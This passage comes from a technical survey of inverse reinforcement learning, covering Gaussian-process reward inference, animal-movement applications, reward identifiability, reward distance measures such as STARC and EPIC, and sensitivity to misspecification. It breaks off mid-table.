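These formulas don't apply directly to IRL, because the observer sees only actions, never rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Leveraged Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Choi and Oh, 2016) points out that this leaves the Gaussian process without training outputs. Each action is only indirect evidence about the rewards of all the states it could lead to, because it depends on those rewards through the agent's planning. As a result, the posterior over rewards is no longer normal and has no simple formula.

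Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, dealt with this by treating the missing outputs as unknowns. Their algorithm, GPIRL, starts with a set of *inducing points*, which are the feature lists of selected states. Call the unknown rewards at these points u, and the kernel's settings θ. For any guess at u and θ, the algorithm fills in the reward of every state with the GP's posterior mean:

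r = K(r,u) K(u,u)⁻¹ u

K(r,u) holds the kernel values between all the states and the inducing points, and K(u,u) those among the inducing points. This is the regression formula without noise, with the guessed rewards in place of measurements. Given r, soft value iteration yields the action probabilities, and these yield the likelihood of the demonstrations D. The algorithm adjusts u and θ together to maximise

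log P(D | r) + log P(u, θ)

The first term measures how well the reward explains the behaviour. The second is the GP's own log likelihood, which for m inducing points is

−½uᵀK(u,u)⁻¹u − ½ log|K(u,u)| − (m/2) log 2π + log P(θ)

The first term of the Gaussian process log likelihood penalises reward values u that vary in ways the kernel makes unlikely, and the second penalises complicated kernels. Calculating the likelihood of the observed behaviour exactly would require averaging over every reward function compatible with u. Levine and colleagues couldn't compute that average, so they set the variance around the posterior mean to zero.

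The junction from the last section shows how the two terms interact. The agent turns left to A on 73 of 100 visits and right to B on the rest. Suppose that s² is 1 and that A and B are many length scales apart, so their rewards are independent. The most probable rewards are then about 0.49 for A and −0.49 for B. The prior shrinks the difference slightly, from 0.99 to 0.97, and centres the two rewards on zero.

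If A and B are only a seventh of a length scale apart, their rewards have a correlation of 0.99. A large difference between the rewards is then very improbable, and the best estimate of the difference drops to 0.31. With that difference, the model predicts left turns on only 58% of visits. The objective is −63.8, compared with −58.6 when A and B are far apart (leaving out the constant and the prior on θ), so the algorithm can raise the objective by shortening the length scale. GPIRL learns which features matter in this way, giving short length scales to features that help to explain the agent's choices and long ones to the others.

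GPIRL can choose its outputs, which creates a problem that ordinary regression doesn't have. The term −½ log|K(u,u)| grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1. In regression, the noise and the need to fit measured outputs stop the objective from growing with it, but GPIRL can set all the rewards to nearly zero. At the junction, rewards near zero and a correlation within 10⁻¹² of 1 give an objective of −55.8, the best of the three, although this reward doesn't explain the agent's behaviour. Levine and colleagues avoid such solutions with a prior on θ that penalises inducing points whose rewards are nearly identical. They also treat the positions of the inducing points as slightly noisy and add a penalty that favours a small number of relevant features.

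The computation needed to invert K(u,u) grows with the cube of the number of inducing points, so halving their number cuts it by a factor of eight. Levine and colleagues used the states in the demonstrations plus some random states as inducing points. The objective can have several peaks. With a more flexible kernel, designed for rewards that jump between constant levels, they had to restart the search from random settings to find a good peak reliably.

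### Objectworld and the highway

Levine and colleagues tested GPIRL in *objectworld*, a 32-by-32 grid scattered with objects that each have an inner and an outer colour. The true reward is positive on squares within three steps of outer colour 1 and two steps of outer colour 2, negative on squares near colour 1 only, and zero elsewhere. Being near colour 2 is therefore valuable only near colour 1, which a weighted sum of distances can't represent. The inner colours and any other outer colours don't affect the reward. The agent can step in four directions or stay put, and 30% of the time it moves in a random direction instead.

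Each demonstration was an eight-step path. The baselines included maximum entropy IRL, with and without a penalty that favours few features, and FIRL, an earlier method that builds new features by combining the ones supplied. Levine and colleagues measured the regret of each method's policy in the original grid and in four new grids with different object placements, and repeated each test eight times. With 16 or more demonstrations, GPIRL's rewards led to policies about as good as those for the true reward. It still performed this well as they raised the number of colours from 2 to 12.

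Lee and colleagues later ran a similar test with two colours and published exact figures. These are average regrets over eight runs:

| Method | 10 demonstrations | 40 | 160 | 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPIRL | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 18.33 | 15.68 | 13.79 | 13.70 |
| Abbeel and Ng's algorithm | 32.20 | 34.16 | 31.17 | 33.18 |

GPIRL's regret fell by a factor of eight as the number of demonstrations increased, while the two linear methods improved little or not at all. More data can't help a method much when it can't represent any reward close to the true one.

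The second test was a driving simulator with three lanes. The demonstrator drove as fast as possible, except within two car lengths of a police vehicle, where it drove no faster than twice the speed of traffic. When the features were binned distances, GPIRL did only slightly better than the older methods on the original highway, but much better on new ones. The older methods had learned rewards that worked on the original highway but used the wrong features, which was hard to detect from that highway alone.

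Levine and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks that are hard for linear methods, and that maximum entropy IRL should do about as well when someone already knows the right features. Their artificial demonstrations also came from the same behavioural model that GPIRL assumes. The driving test is more convincing on this point, because they repeated it with human drivers and GPIRL did about as well. However, the new grids and highways were mild changes, since objects and vehicles moved but the features, the reward rule and the dynamics stayed the same. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) still uses Objectworld as a benchmark, to check a method for demonstrators with different rewards.

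### Changing the evidence, the kernel or the target

Other researchers have kept the GP and changed what surrounds it. Qiao and Beling (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, give each action its own GP and treat the observations as preferences. If the agent took action a in some state and not action b, then a probably has the higher expected return. The probability of this preference is

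Φ((Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)) / (√2 σ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the size of the noise. If the agent took several actions in the same state, the likelihood favours equal returns for them. Qiao and Beling compute Q as if the agent will carry on with the observed policy, so Q is a linear function of the rewards, as in Ng and Russell's linear programme. For a fixed kernel, the search then has a single peak, which GPIRL can't guarantee. In one test, an underpowered car had to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The method saw behaviour in half of the states and predicted the rewards in the rest, and the resulting policy escaped about as quickly as one trained on the true reward.

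An expert driver rarely heads for the edge of the road, so expert demonstrations contain little evidence about how bad that is. Lee and colleagues therefore add demonstrations of what not to do. Each demonstrator i has a proficiency lᵢ between −1 and +1, and the kernel between two demonstrators' rewards is multiplied by cos(π|lᵢ − lⱼ|/2). This factor is 1 for two experts and −1 for an expert and a fully bad demonstrator, so evidence that the bad demonstrator likes a state counts as evidence that the expert dislikes it. A demonstrator with proficiency 0 gives no information about the expert's reward. In objectworld, Lee and colleagues' method had a regret of 0.12 with 160 demonstrations, 30% of them bad, compared with 0.17 for GPIRL with 320 good ones. But the bad demonstrators pursued the exact opposite of the true reward, which few real drivers do. Lee and colleagues distinguish bad demonstrations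 from failed ones, such as a clumsy driver's mistakes, which are a different kind of evidence.

The squared exponential kernel can also be a poor measure of which states have similar rewards. In a test called *binary world*, every square is red or blue, and a state's features are the colours of the three-by-three block of squares centred on it. The reward is +1 if exactly four of the nine are blue, −1 if five are, and 0 otherwise. Changing one square can turn the best reward into the worst, while two patterns with the same reward may differ in eight squares. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (Jin, Damianou and colleagues, 2015) adds a second GP before the original one. The added GP maps the features to new coordinates, and the original GP maps those coordinates to rewards. After training, states with the same reward formed clusters in the new coordinates. Plain GPIRL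 performed satisfactorily in the world where it had demonstrations, but the deep version performed far better in new worlds.

Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization*, use a GP for a different purpose. In their method, BO-IRL, each input to the GP is a whole reward function, described by a few parameters, and the output is how badly that reward fits the demonstrations. Because testing a reward is slow, the GP predicts the fit of untested rewards and the algorithm tests the most promising one next. An ordinary kernel does badly here, because two rewards that differ by a constant have distant parameters but produce the same behaviour. Balakrishnan and colleagues first convert each reward into a comparison between the demonstrated path and random paths with the same start and length:

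exp(R(demonstrated path)) / [exp(R(demonstrated path)) + Σ exp(R(random path))]

A constant added to the reward cancels out, and so does potential shaping if the paths are long enough. In a simulation of a Swedish town's road network, BO-IRL matched the expert's performance after two tests on average, while Bayesian IRL needed 98 and succeeded in only 80% of runs.

When a robot arm had to reach a target, more searching found reward functions that fitted the demonstrations better, but the resulting policies succeeded less often. One of these functions rewarded the robot for being anywhere inside a large sphere around the target. Every demonstration ended inside the sphere, so the fit was excellent, but the robot no longer had an incentive to reach the target itself. The GP's variance does not reveal this problem, because it measures uncertainty about how well an untested reward function fits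 the demonstrations, not how unfamiliar a state is.

### Lions and seabirds

All the methods above need a Markov decision process, which is hard to specify for a wild animal when an ecologist may have only a GPS track. Cobb, Markham and Roberts (2017), in *Learning from lions*, infer a map of attraction directly from such tracks. They fit a GP to the animal's position as a function of time. The derivative of a GP is also a GP, so this fit gives a distribution over the animal's acceleration at every moment. They assume that the animal accelerates in the direction in which utility rises fastest, like a particle in a force field. A second GP interpolates the accelerations over space and time, and places where they converge are treated as attractors.

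Cobb and colleagues also use the second GP's uncertainty, comparing the posterior at each place with the prior using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A value near zero means that the model has probably returned to its prior and that the tracks contain no sign of anything important there.

They applied this to 200 GPS readings from one lion in southern Zimbabwe, taken over 11 days and 16 hours. The strongest attractors were close to two waterholes, although the model was not given their positions. These were the waterholes the lion visited most often, so a simple map of where it spent its time might have shown the same places.

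Cobb, Markham and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Sources and Sinks in the Presence of Multiple Agents*, tested the method on simulated agents whose attractors varied in strength. With four tracks, its mean squared error was 62, compared with 24 for a simple cubic formula. With eight tracks, its error fell to 0.9, compared with 19 for the formula. They also analysed shearwaters, seabirds that other researchers had released 400 kilometres from their colony. For normal birds, the model found an attractor at the colony. For birds that had lost their sense of smell, it found one along the coast of southern France, which fits the original researchers' suggestion that these birds navigate by the coastline.

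Because the model has no decision process, it cannot represent planning. An animal that detours around a fence to reach water accelerates away from the water for a while, and the model treats this as repulsion. In the shearwater data, the release point appeared as a repeller during the first hours. But the researchers had put the birds there, so the outward flight need not mean that the birds disliked the place. An attractor in this model summarises movement, and further evidence is needed to show that the animal values what is there.

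### Uncertainty in unfamiliar states

GPIRL uses only the posterior mean to predict rewards in new states. Suppose the junction also leads to a third place, C, many length scales from both A and B. The demonstrations contain no evidence about C, so its mean reward is the prior mean of 0, compared with 0.49 for A and −0.49 for B. A model that uses these means predicts that an agent choosing between C and B will go to C 62% of the time. The variance of 1 at C would show that its estimated reward comes entirely from the prior, but the mean alone cannot show this.

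Ignoring the variance matters more when a planner acts on the rewards. Suppose that every state in the demonstrations has a reward of about −1. Three length scales away from those states, the posterior mean is −0.01, so a planner that uses only the mean will head for the least familiar part of the environment. If it subtracts one standard deviation from the mean, the unfamiliar states score about −1.01 and the planner no longer prefers them. In 2011, Levine and colleagues suggested this kind of caution and also suggested asking the expert for more demonstrations where the variance is high, but GPIRL does neither.

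A measure of GPIRL's uncertainty about the reward has to include uncertainty about u, the rewards at the inducing points. Adding the standard variance formula would leave this out, because the formula treats u as known. It would give a variance near zero at the inducing points, even though the algorithm only inferred their rewards from behaviour. Some of these points are random states that the demonstrator may never have visited.

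*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) uses a GP to infer the constraints that a demonstrator respects. Its method learns them more efficiently than an earlier one that relied on the posterior mean, because it also draws whole functions from the posterior.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) tracks uncertainty about the rewards themselves. For each state and action, a neural network produces a mean Q-value, a standard deviation and a position in a learned feature space. A kernel on these positions gives the correlations between Q-values, so in continuous environments the result is a GP over Q-values. The rewards then follow by subtraction, as in the last section.

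They tested the uncertainty on 100 random grids of 64 squares, with five demonstrations of five steps in each. The method's 90% intervals contained the true reward 90% of the time, compared with 52% for AVRIL, an earlier fast method that keeps a single estimate of the Q-values. The grids had normally distributed rewards and demonstrators with the kind of noise the method assumes, so this is good evidence that the approximation works when its assumptions hold.

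Bajgar and colleagues also used this uncertainty to compute cautious policies, which maximise the average return over the worst tenth of the posterior. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy 100 under the true reward, their method's worst-tenth score rose only from 49.0 to 49.7, well within the margin of error, while its expected return fell from 106 to 90. They suggest that the method captures the extremes of the posterior less accurately than its mean. The uncertainty was more useful for deciding where to ask for the next demonstration. In Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, this worked much better than choosing starting points at random. Because the method trains its posterior only where it has data, Bajgar and colleagues recommend adding states that the expert did not visit.

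*GP–RL–MPC* describes the variance as uncertainty conditional on the fitted GP's assumptions and parameters, so even a carefully computed variance can be wrong if those assumptions are. In binary world, suppose that the observer knows that a pattern with four blue squares has a reward of +1, and uses a kernel with variance 1 and a length scale of three squares. If one more square turns blue, the GP predicts a reward of 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.32, but the true reward is −1, about six standard deviations away. The error comes from the assumption that similar patterns have similar rewards. A shorter length scale would make the GP less confident in this prediction, but also unsure about almost every new pattern.

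The features can fail in the same way. Suppose wetness is one of the features, but all the driving demonstrations took place on dry roads. Since wetness never varied, it can't help explain any choice, so the penalty that favours few relevant features pushes the length scale for wetness towards infinity. The GP then gives the same mean and variance for a wet road as for a dry one.

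## What behaviour cannot reveal about the reward

Even if an observer knows an agent's policy exactly and has the right behavioural model, many reward functions will still explain the agent's behaviour. These rewards form the *feasible set*, and further demonstrations from the same environment won't narrow it. A prior, a penalty or a kernel will favour some of these rewards, but that preference comes from the observer rather than the agent.

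The reward is *identifiable* up to a class of changes if any two rewards in the feasible set differ only by a change in that class. Three kinds of change matter most.

### Shaping, redistribution and scaling

*Potential shaping* starts from a *potential* Φ, which gives an arbitrary number to every state, or zero if the run ends there. It turns the reward R into

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

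Suppose an agent walks from home over a bridge to a shop, where the run ends, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The agent gets 10 only for reaching the shop, so its return is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the bridge has a potential of 5 and home and the shop have potentials of 0, stepping onto the bridge earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and going on to the shop earns 10 − 5 = 5. The return is 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, as before. After discounting, the agent loses by leaving the bridge what it gained by arriving, so walking back and forth between home and the bridge earns nothing overall, even though the shaped reward looks like that of an agent that is fond of bridges.

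The same thing happens on every path. On a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, shaping adds this to the return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, leaving only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). After n steps the remainder is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the run ends at sₙ, then Φ(sₙ) is zero, and if the run never ends, γⁿ shrinks to zero. Either way, shaping changes the return by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, so the agent's choices cannot affect it.

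Under any policy, shaping the reward with a potential Φ lowers the expected return from a state s by Φ(s) and lowers the expected return after each action in that state by the same amount, so the difference between two actions stays the same (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*). The junction from the earlier sections is a simple case, since rewards of 101 for A and 100 for B are rewards of 1 and 0 with a potential of −100 at the junction.

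*Redistribution over next states* changes the rewards for the possible outcomes of an action but keeps their probability-weighted average the same. In the box world, suppose an agent waiting beside an open box gets 1 if the box falls shut, which has a probability of 0.1, and 0 if it stays open. The average is 0.1. A reward of −0.8 if it falls shut and 0.2 if it stays open has the same average. The first reward suggests that the agent likes closed boxes and the second that it dislikes them, yet an agent that maximises its expected return acts identically under both. Outcomes that never happen, such as walking through a wall, can have any reward because they don't affect the average.

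This ambiguity exists only if the reward can depend on the next state. Skalse and Abate say that the analysis of maximum causal entropy agents by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) doesn't capture it, because the rewards in that analysis depend only on the state and action.

*Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number. This multiplies every policy's expected return by that number too, so the ranking of policies does not change.

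Skalse and Abate prove that, in a given environment, two rewards put all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of shaping, redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other.

### What each behavioural model hides

A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ*). Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from every Q* in state s, which multiplies each of these terms by exp(−βΦ(s)). That factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the choice probability, so it cancels. Redistribution doesn't change Q*, so neither transformation changes the agent's behaviour.

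Shaping the reward also leaves the policy of a maximum causal entropy agent unchanged. Subtracting Φ(s) from the agent's soft Q-values gives values that satisfy the soft value equations for the shaped reward. Those equations have only one solution, so these values are the new soft Q-values, and Φ(s) cancels from the policy as before.

In both models, behaviour reveals everything else about the reward if the observer knows β. Doubling the reward, for example, makes the agent's choices more consistent, which the observer can detect. If β is unknown, the reward's scale is hidden too, as at the junction.

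An agent that always acts optimally reveals much less. Skalse and Abate describe its feasible set with a function Ψ that gives each state an arbitrary new value. A reward R₂ has the same optimal actions as R₁ if there is some Ψ for which

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

holds for every state and action, with equality exactly when a is optimal under R₁. In other words, the optimal actions must achieve the new value and every other action must fall short, but it can fall short by any amount.

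| Change to the reward | Optimal agent | Boltzmann or maximum causal entropy agent, β known | Boltzmann or maximum causal entropy agent, β unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | hidden | hidden | hidden |
| Redistribution over next states | hidden | hidden | hidden |
| Positive scaling | hidden | visible | hidden |
| Other changes that keep the same actions optimal | hidden | visible | visible |

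An agent's mistakes can reveal more about its reward than optimal behaviour does. If a road forks three ways and an optimal agent always goes to A, the observer learns that A is best but not how B compares with C. A Boltzmann agent chooses better options more often but sometimes takes the others, so how often it goes to B and to C shows how much it prefers one to the other. This inference depends on the agent making mistakes exactly as the model assumes.

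These results assume that the observer knows the whole policy, but in practice the observer sees only what the agent does in the states it visits. Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy agents sometimes take every action, so unlimited data would show every reachable transition. An optimal agent, however, may never enter large parts of its environment. Skalse and colleagues show that the rewards there can be almost anything, provided that the rewards on the way in are low enough to explain why the agent stays out.

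Skalse and colleagues credit Kim and colleagues (2021) with earlier results for particular classes of tasks.

### When the ambiguity does no harm

Whether ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants to compute from the reward. Skalse and colleagues consider the ambiguity harmless for a given purpose if every reward in the feasible set gives the same answer.

For Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy agents, planning in the original environment passes the test. Rewards in the feasible set differ only by shaping and redistribution, and also by scaling if β is unknown, and none of these changes affects the order of policies. The best policy for any reward in the set is therefore also best for the true reward, so an observer who plans with any of them has zero regret. In the shop example, an observer who wrongly concludes that the agent likes bridges will still plan the same walk.

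This guarantee holds only with unlimited data, the right behavioural model, and the same dynamics and discount factor as before. It also covers only decisions about policies. It does not settle whether the agent values the bridge for its own sake, because the rewards in the feasible set differ on that.

The guarantee is weaker for optimal agents. The observer can still find an optimal policy, but can't always tell which of two suboptimal policies is better, except in trivial environments. This matters in practice because many learning algorithms find a good policy rather than the best one.

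Even this weaker guarantee assumes that the agent takes every optimal action at least some of the time. Suppose an agent always goes left to A instead of going to B. It may prefer A, or it may be indifferent and go left out of habit. An observer who concludes that the agent is indifferent might plan a trip to B, which would be a mistake if the agent prefers A. Skalse and Abate prove that when agents may break ties in this way, their behaviour doesn't always determine which policies are optimal.

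An observer can reduce the ambiguity by watching the same agent in several environments or by using other kinds of evidence. Suppose the observer can ask the agent to choose between short stretches of a path. Stepping onto the bridge and stopping there is worth 0 under the original reward and 4.5 under the shaped one, so an agent with the shaped reward would choose it over doing nothing much more often than an agent with the original reward would. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the answers contain Boltzmann noise with a known β, enough of these comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition exactly. Noiseless answers reveal less, because they show only which stretch is better and not by how much.

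### Measuring the distance between two rewards

An observer may also want to know how different two rewards are, for instance to see how far apart the members of a feasible set lie. Euclidean distance, the obvious measure, treats each reward function as a list of numbers and can mislead about differences in behaviour. At the junction, rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B produce the same behaviour as rewards of 101 and 100, but the distance between them is about 141. Swapping rewards of 0.01 and 0 between A and B reverses the agent's preference but moves the reward function a distance of only about 0.014.

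Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) argue in *STARC* that the common alternatives for evaluating a learned reward also have problems. A test set shows only that the reward is accurate on similar data, and optimising the reward leads the agent away from such data. Optimising the learned reward and scoring the resulting policy under the true reward takes a lot of computation, and it doesn't separate errors in the reward from errors in the optimisation.

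They propose a family of measures called STARC (standardised reward comparison), which remove the three harmless differences before comparing anything.

The first step is to *canonicalise*, which means replacing each reward with a standard version that is the same for all rewards that differ only by shaping and redistribution. One way is to choose a fixed policy, such as acting at random, compute the expected return V of that policy from every state, and set

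c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where S′ is a random next state drawn from the dynamics. Taking the average removes redistribution. Shaping adds γΦ(S′) − Φ(s) to the reward, but it also lowers V(s) by Φ(s) and V(S′) by Φ(S′), so the changes cancel.

The next step is to *normalise* the standard version by dividing it by its size, so that scaling no longer matters. A reward that is zero everywhere stays as it is.

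The last step is to *compare* the results with an ordinary distance. Skalse and Abate use half the Euclidean distance, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

Suppose the rewards at the junction are 1 for A and 0 for B, so a random policy earns 0.5 on average. Canonicalising subtracts this average to give 0.5 and −0.5, and normalising scales these to 0.71 and −0.71. Rewards of 101 for A and 100 for B give the same pair of numbers, so their distance from the original rewards is 0. Rewards of 0 for A and 0.01 for B give −0.71 and 0.71, so their distance from the original rewards is 1, the maximum.

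An optimal agent choosing among three destinations reveals little about its rewards. If it always goes to A, its rewards for A, B and C could be 1, 0.99 and −2, or they could be 1, −2 and 0.99. On this measure, the distance between those two sets of rewards is 0.86.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that the distance limits regret. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under reward R₁. If R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

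J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (highest J₁ − lowest J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

where d is the distance and U is a constant that doesn't depend on the rewards or policies. So if the distance is small, switching to a policy that R₂ favours can't cost much under R₁. They also prove a bound in the other direction: if the distance is large, there is some switch that R₂ favours and that costs a lot under R₁. In the example with three destinations, the second reward favours switching from B to C. Under the first reward, that switch loses 2.99 out of a total range of 3. Any other measure with both bounds must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

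### Two earlier measures

STARC followed two earlier measures, and Skalse and colleagues criticise both. Gleave and colleagues proposed EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison) in 2020. It also canonicalises each reward:

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn independently from distributions that the user chooses. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two canonicalised rewards over random transitions, and returns √((1 − ρ)/2).

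EPIC ignores shaping and scaling, and it doesn't require knowledge of the dynamics. But it doesn't ignore redistribution, and it gives weight to transitions that can't happen. Two rewards can therefore rank policies identically and still have a positive EPIC distance. EPIC distance does give a bound on regret, but the bound is proportional to the size of the numbers in the reward function. Those numbers can be huge even if the best and worst policies earn nearly the same return, and then the bound doesn't rule out even the worst policy.

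DARD (dynamics-aware reward distance), which Wulfe and colleagues proposed in 2022, draws next states from the dynamics instead. This can make it more accurate when the dynamics are known, but impossible transitions still affect it. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that moves round a loop of three states whatever it does. All policies are then equally good under any reward, but two rewards that differ only on impossible transitions can still have a positive DARD distance. Wulfe and colleagues didn't prove a bound on regret.

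Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. They measured how closely three measures of the distance between rewards tracked the regret between optimal policies. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a version of STARC that used the same norms. Different norms raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, while another choice of norms lowered the correlation for EPIC's canonicalisation to 0.052. The choice of norms can therefore matter more than the choice between the three measures.

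STARC is harder to use in large environments, where one has to estimate it from samples. Skalse and colleagues tried this with a simulated robot arm. On a scale from 0 to 2, they estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy, though the correct distance is 0. The estimates did put the other rewards in the right order, with 1.26 for a similar reward, 1.38 for a random one and 1.71 for the exact opposite. At least in this test, the estimates were useful for ranking rewards but not for deciding whether a particular reward was close enough to the true one.

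### Choosing from the feasible set

A STARC distance applies to one environment. If the observer uses the reward in another environment or under new constraints, rewards in the feasible set may lead to different policies, so the observer has to choose one. Most existing algorithms choose arbitrarily. Lazzati and Metelli propose two ways to choose that are more principled.

One approach is to prepare for the worst, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. For each possible decision, the observer finds the reward in the feasible set that would make that decision turn out worst, then picks the decision whose worst case is least bad. The calculation also gives the size of that worst case, so the observer knows in advance how wrong they could be.

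In one example, Alice has preferences over a ball, a square and a triangle that lie along a three-lane road. The observer wants to know how much more she values a policy of always steering right than one of always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. The observer has one demonstration and five comparisons, and the rewards that fit them give differences from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which can't be wrong by more than 0.82. An estimate from an arbitrary reward that fits the evidence could be wrong by as much as 1.64. The robust method makes clear that the range includes zero, but it can't determine which policy Alice prefers from this evidence.

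Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles only questions about how much better one policy is than another. The amount of data it needs grows with 1/ε² for an additional error of ε. For other problems, finding the worst case can be computationally hard. If the observer wants a single reward rather than a decision, the robust choice may lie outside the feasible set, as the centre of a ring lies outside the ring, in which case it would not fully explain the observed behaviour.

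The other approach is to minimise the average regret over the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) do this in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, arguing that worst-case methods can be too conservative. As in Bayesian IRL, minimising average regret is the same as planning with the average reward, which they call the *centroid*.

The feasible set is infinitely large, so they have to average over a bounded part of it. A natural choice is to let every reward range from −1 to 1, but then some policies are optimal for a larger share of the rewards than others, which favours those policies before the observer has seen anything. Lazzati and Metelli therefore limit the values of states and the advantages of actions instead, in a way that gives every policy an equal share. After rescaling, the centroids turn out to be very simple:

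- for an optimal agent, 1 for the action the agent takes in each visited state and 0 for the others
- for a maximum causal entropy agent, log π(a | s)
- for a Boltzmann agent, log π(a | s) minus the logarithm of the highest action probability in that state

The observer can calculate all three formulas directly from the demonstrations, without planning or knowing the dynamics. The formulas for the two noisy agents assume the agent visits every state. For an agent that always takes the same action in each state, the estimate is exact once the data include every state the agent visits. If there are 100 such states and the rarest appears in a tenth of runs, 76 runs are enough to include them all with 95% confidence. For noisy agents, the number of runs needed grows with 1/ε² and is larger if some actions are rare.

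If the behavioural model is right, the best policy for the centroid is also optimal for the true reward in the original environment. In a new environment there is no such guarantee. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an agent that can go to A, B or C always goes to A. If the road to A then closes, a planner using the worst-case method chooses between B and C at random, which limits the expected loss to 0.5. The centroid gives B and C the same reward, so a planner that uses it may always go to B and could lose as much as 1.

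A more serious problem is that the centroid for a maximum causal entropy agent is again, up to scale, (1/β) log π(a | s), which rewards the agent's actions whatever they lead to. Lazzati and Metelli tested their centroids on a ten-by-ten grid by reversing the direction commands, so that "left" moved the agent right. The resulting policies tended to repeat the expert's commands, even though these now led the opposite way. The original demonstrations don't show whether the expert cared about the commands, which would make this behaviour correct, or about the places, which would make it wrong.

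## When the observer's model of the agent is wrong

The guarantees in the last section assume that the observer has the right behavioural model, but real agents rarely fit any model exactly. People misjudge risks, overvalue the near future and hold false beliefs about what their actions will do, while most IRL algorithms treat them as optimal apart from random noise. *Misspecification* is a mismatch between the assumed model and how the agent acts.

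Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and some outcome three steps away. Since 0.9³ is 0.729, the later outcome must be worth 1/0.729 to the agent, or about 1.37. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.99 underestimates the agent's impatience and therefore infers a value of only 1/0.99³, or about 1.03.

The observer's model correctly predicts that the agent is indifferent in the original choice, so the error shows up only when the delay changes. If the agent were offered either the same outcome immediately or something worth 1.2, the observer would expect it to choose the second, but it would choose the first. The error also grows by a factor of 1.1 with each step of delay, so the inferred value of an outcome 20 steps away would be too low by a factor of nearly seven.

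### What counts as robust

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, define when an observer can live with such errors. In their set-up, the agent turns its reward into a policy in one way, and the observer infers the reward by assuming another. The assumed model is *ε-robust* to the agent's real way of acting if it meets four conditions:

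- Whatever the agent's true reward, the inferred reward is within a distance ε of it.
- The inferred reward would also be that close if the assumed model were right. This excludes models that succeed only because two mistakes happen to cancel.
- The agent never shows a policy that is impossible under the assumed model, so the observer can always find a reward that fits.
- The assumed model and the real one differ for at least one reward, since otherwise there is no misspecification.

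The distance between two rewards is measured with STARC, which is 0 if they rank policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in the opposite order. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart, so a guarantee that the distance is at most 0.5 is worth very little. The definition is also worst-case, so a single bad pair of rewards violates it.

An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), used a stricter standard. The inferred reward had to have exactly the same optimal policies as the true one, or rank all policies in exactly the same order. The standard models tolerate these errors:

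| Observer's model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | none | none |
| Boltzmann | any, if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | no simple description | a wrong β |

A wrong β is harmless here because it only rescales the inferred reward. The Boltzmann model's tolerance in the middle column is more useful. For example, an agent might take the best of several roads 80% of the time and otherwise pick one of the rest at random, however bad it is. An observer using the Boltzmann model will correctly infer which road is best, but will also conclude that the others are all equally good.

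### How small errors become large ones

Skalse and Abate wrote in 2023 that a nearly correct discount factor or model of the dynamics would presumably lead to a similar ranking of policies. Their 2024 theorems show that this isn't guaranteed. If the observer's discount factor differs from the agent's at all, none of the standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5. The only exception is an environment where actions don't affect what happens next.

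The proof uses potential shaping, which is harmless only if the discount factor is right. In the shop example from the last section, suppose that the agent can also go straight from home to the shop, and still gets 10 for reaching it. Shaping with a potential of 100 on the bridge and a discount factor of 0.99 adds 99 for stepping onto the bridge and subtracts 100 from the step after it, which leaves −90 for going on to the shop. The returns are then:

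| Reward | Straight to the shop | Over the bridge, γ = 0.99 | Over the bridge, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 9.9 | 9 |
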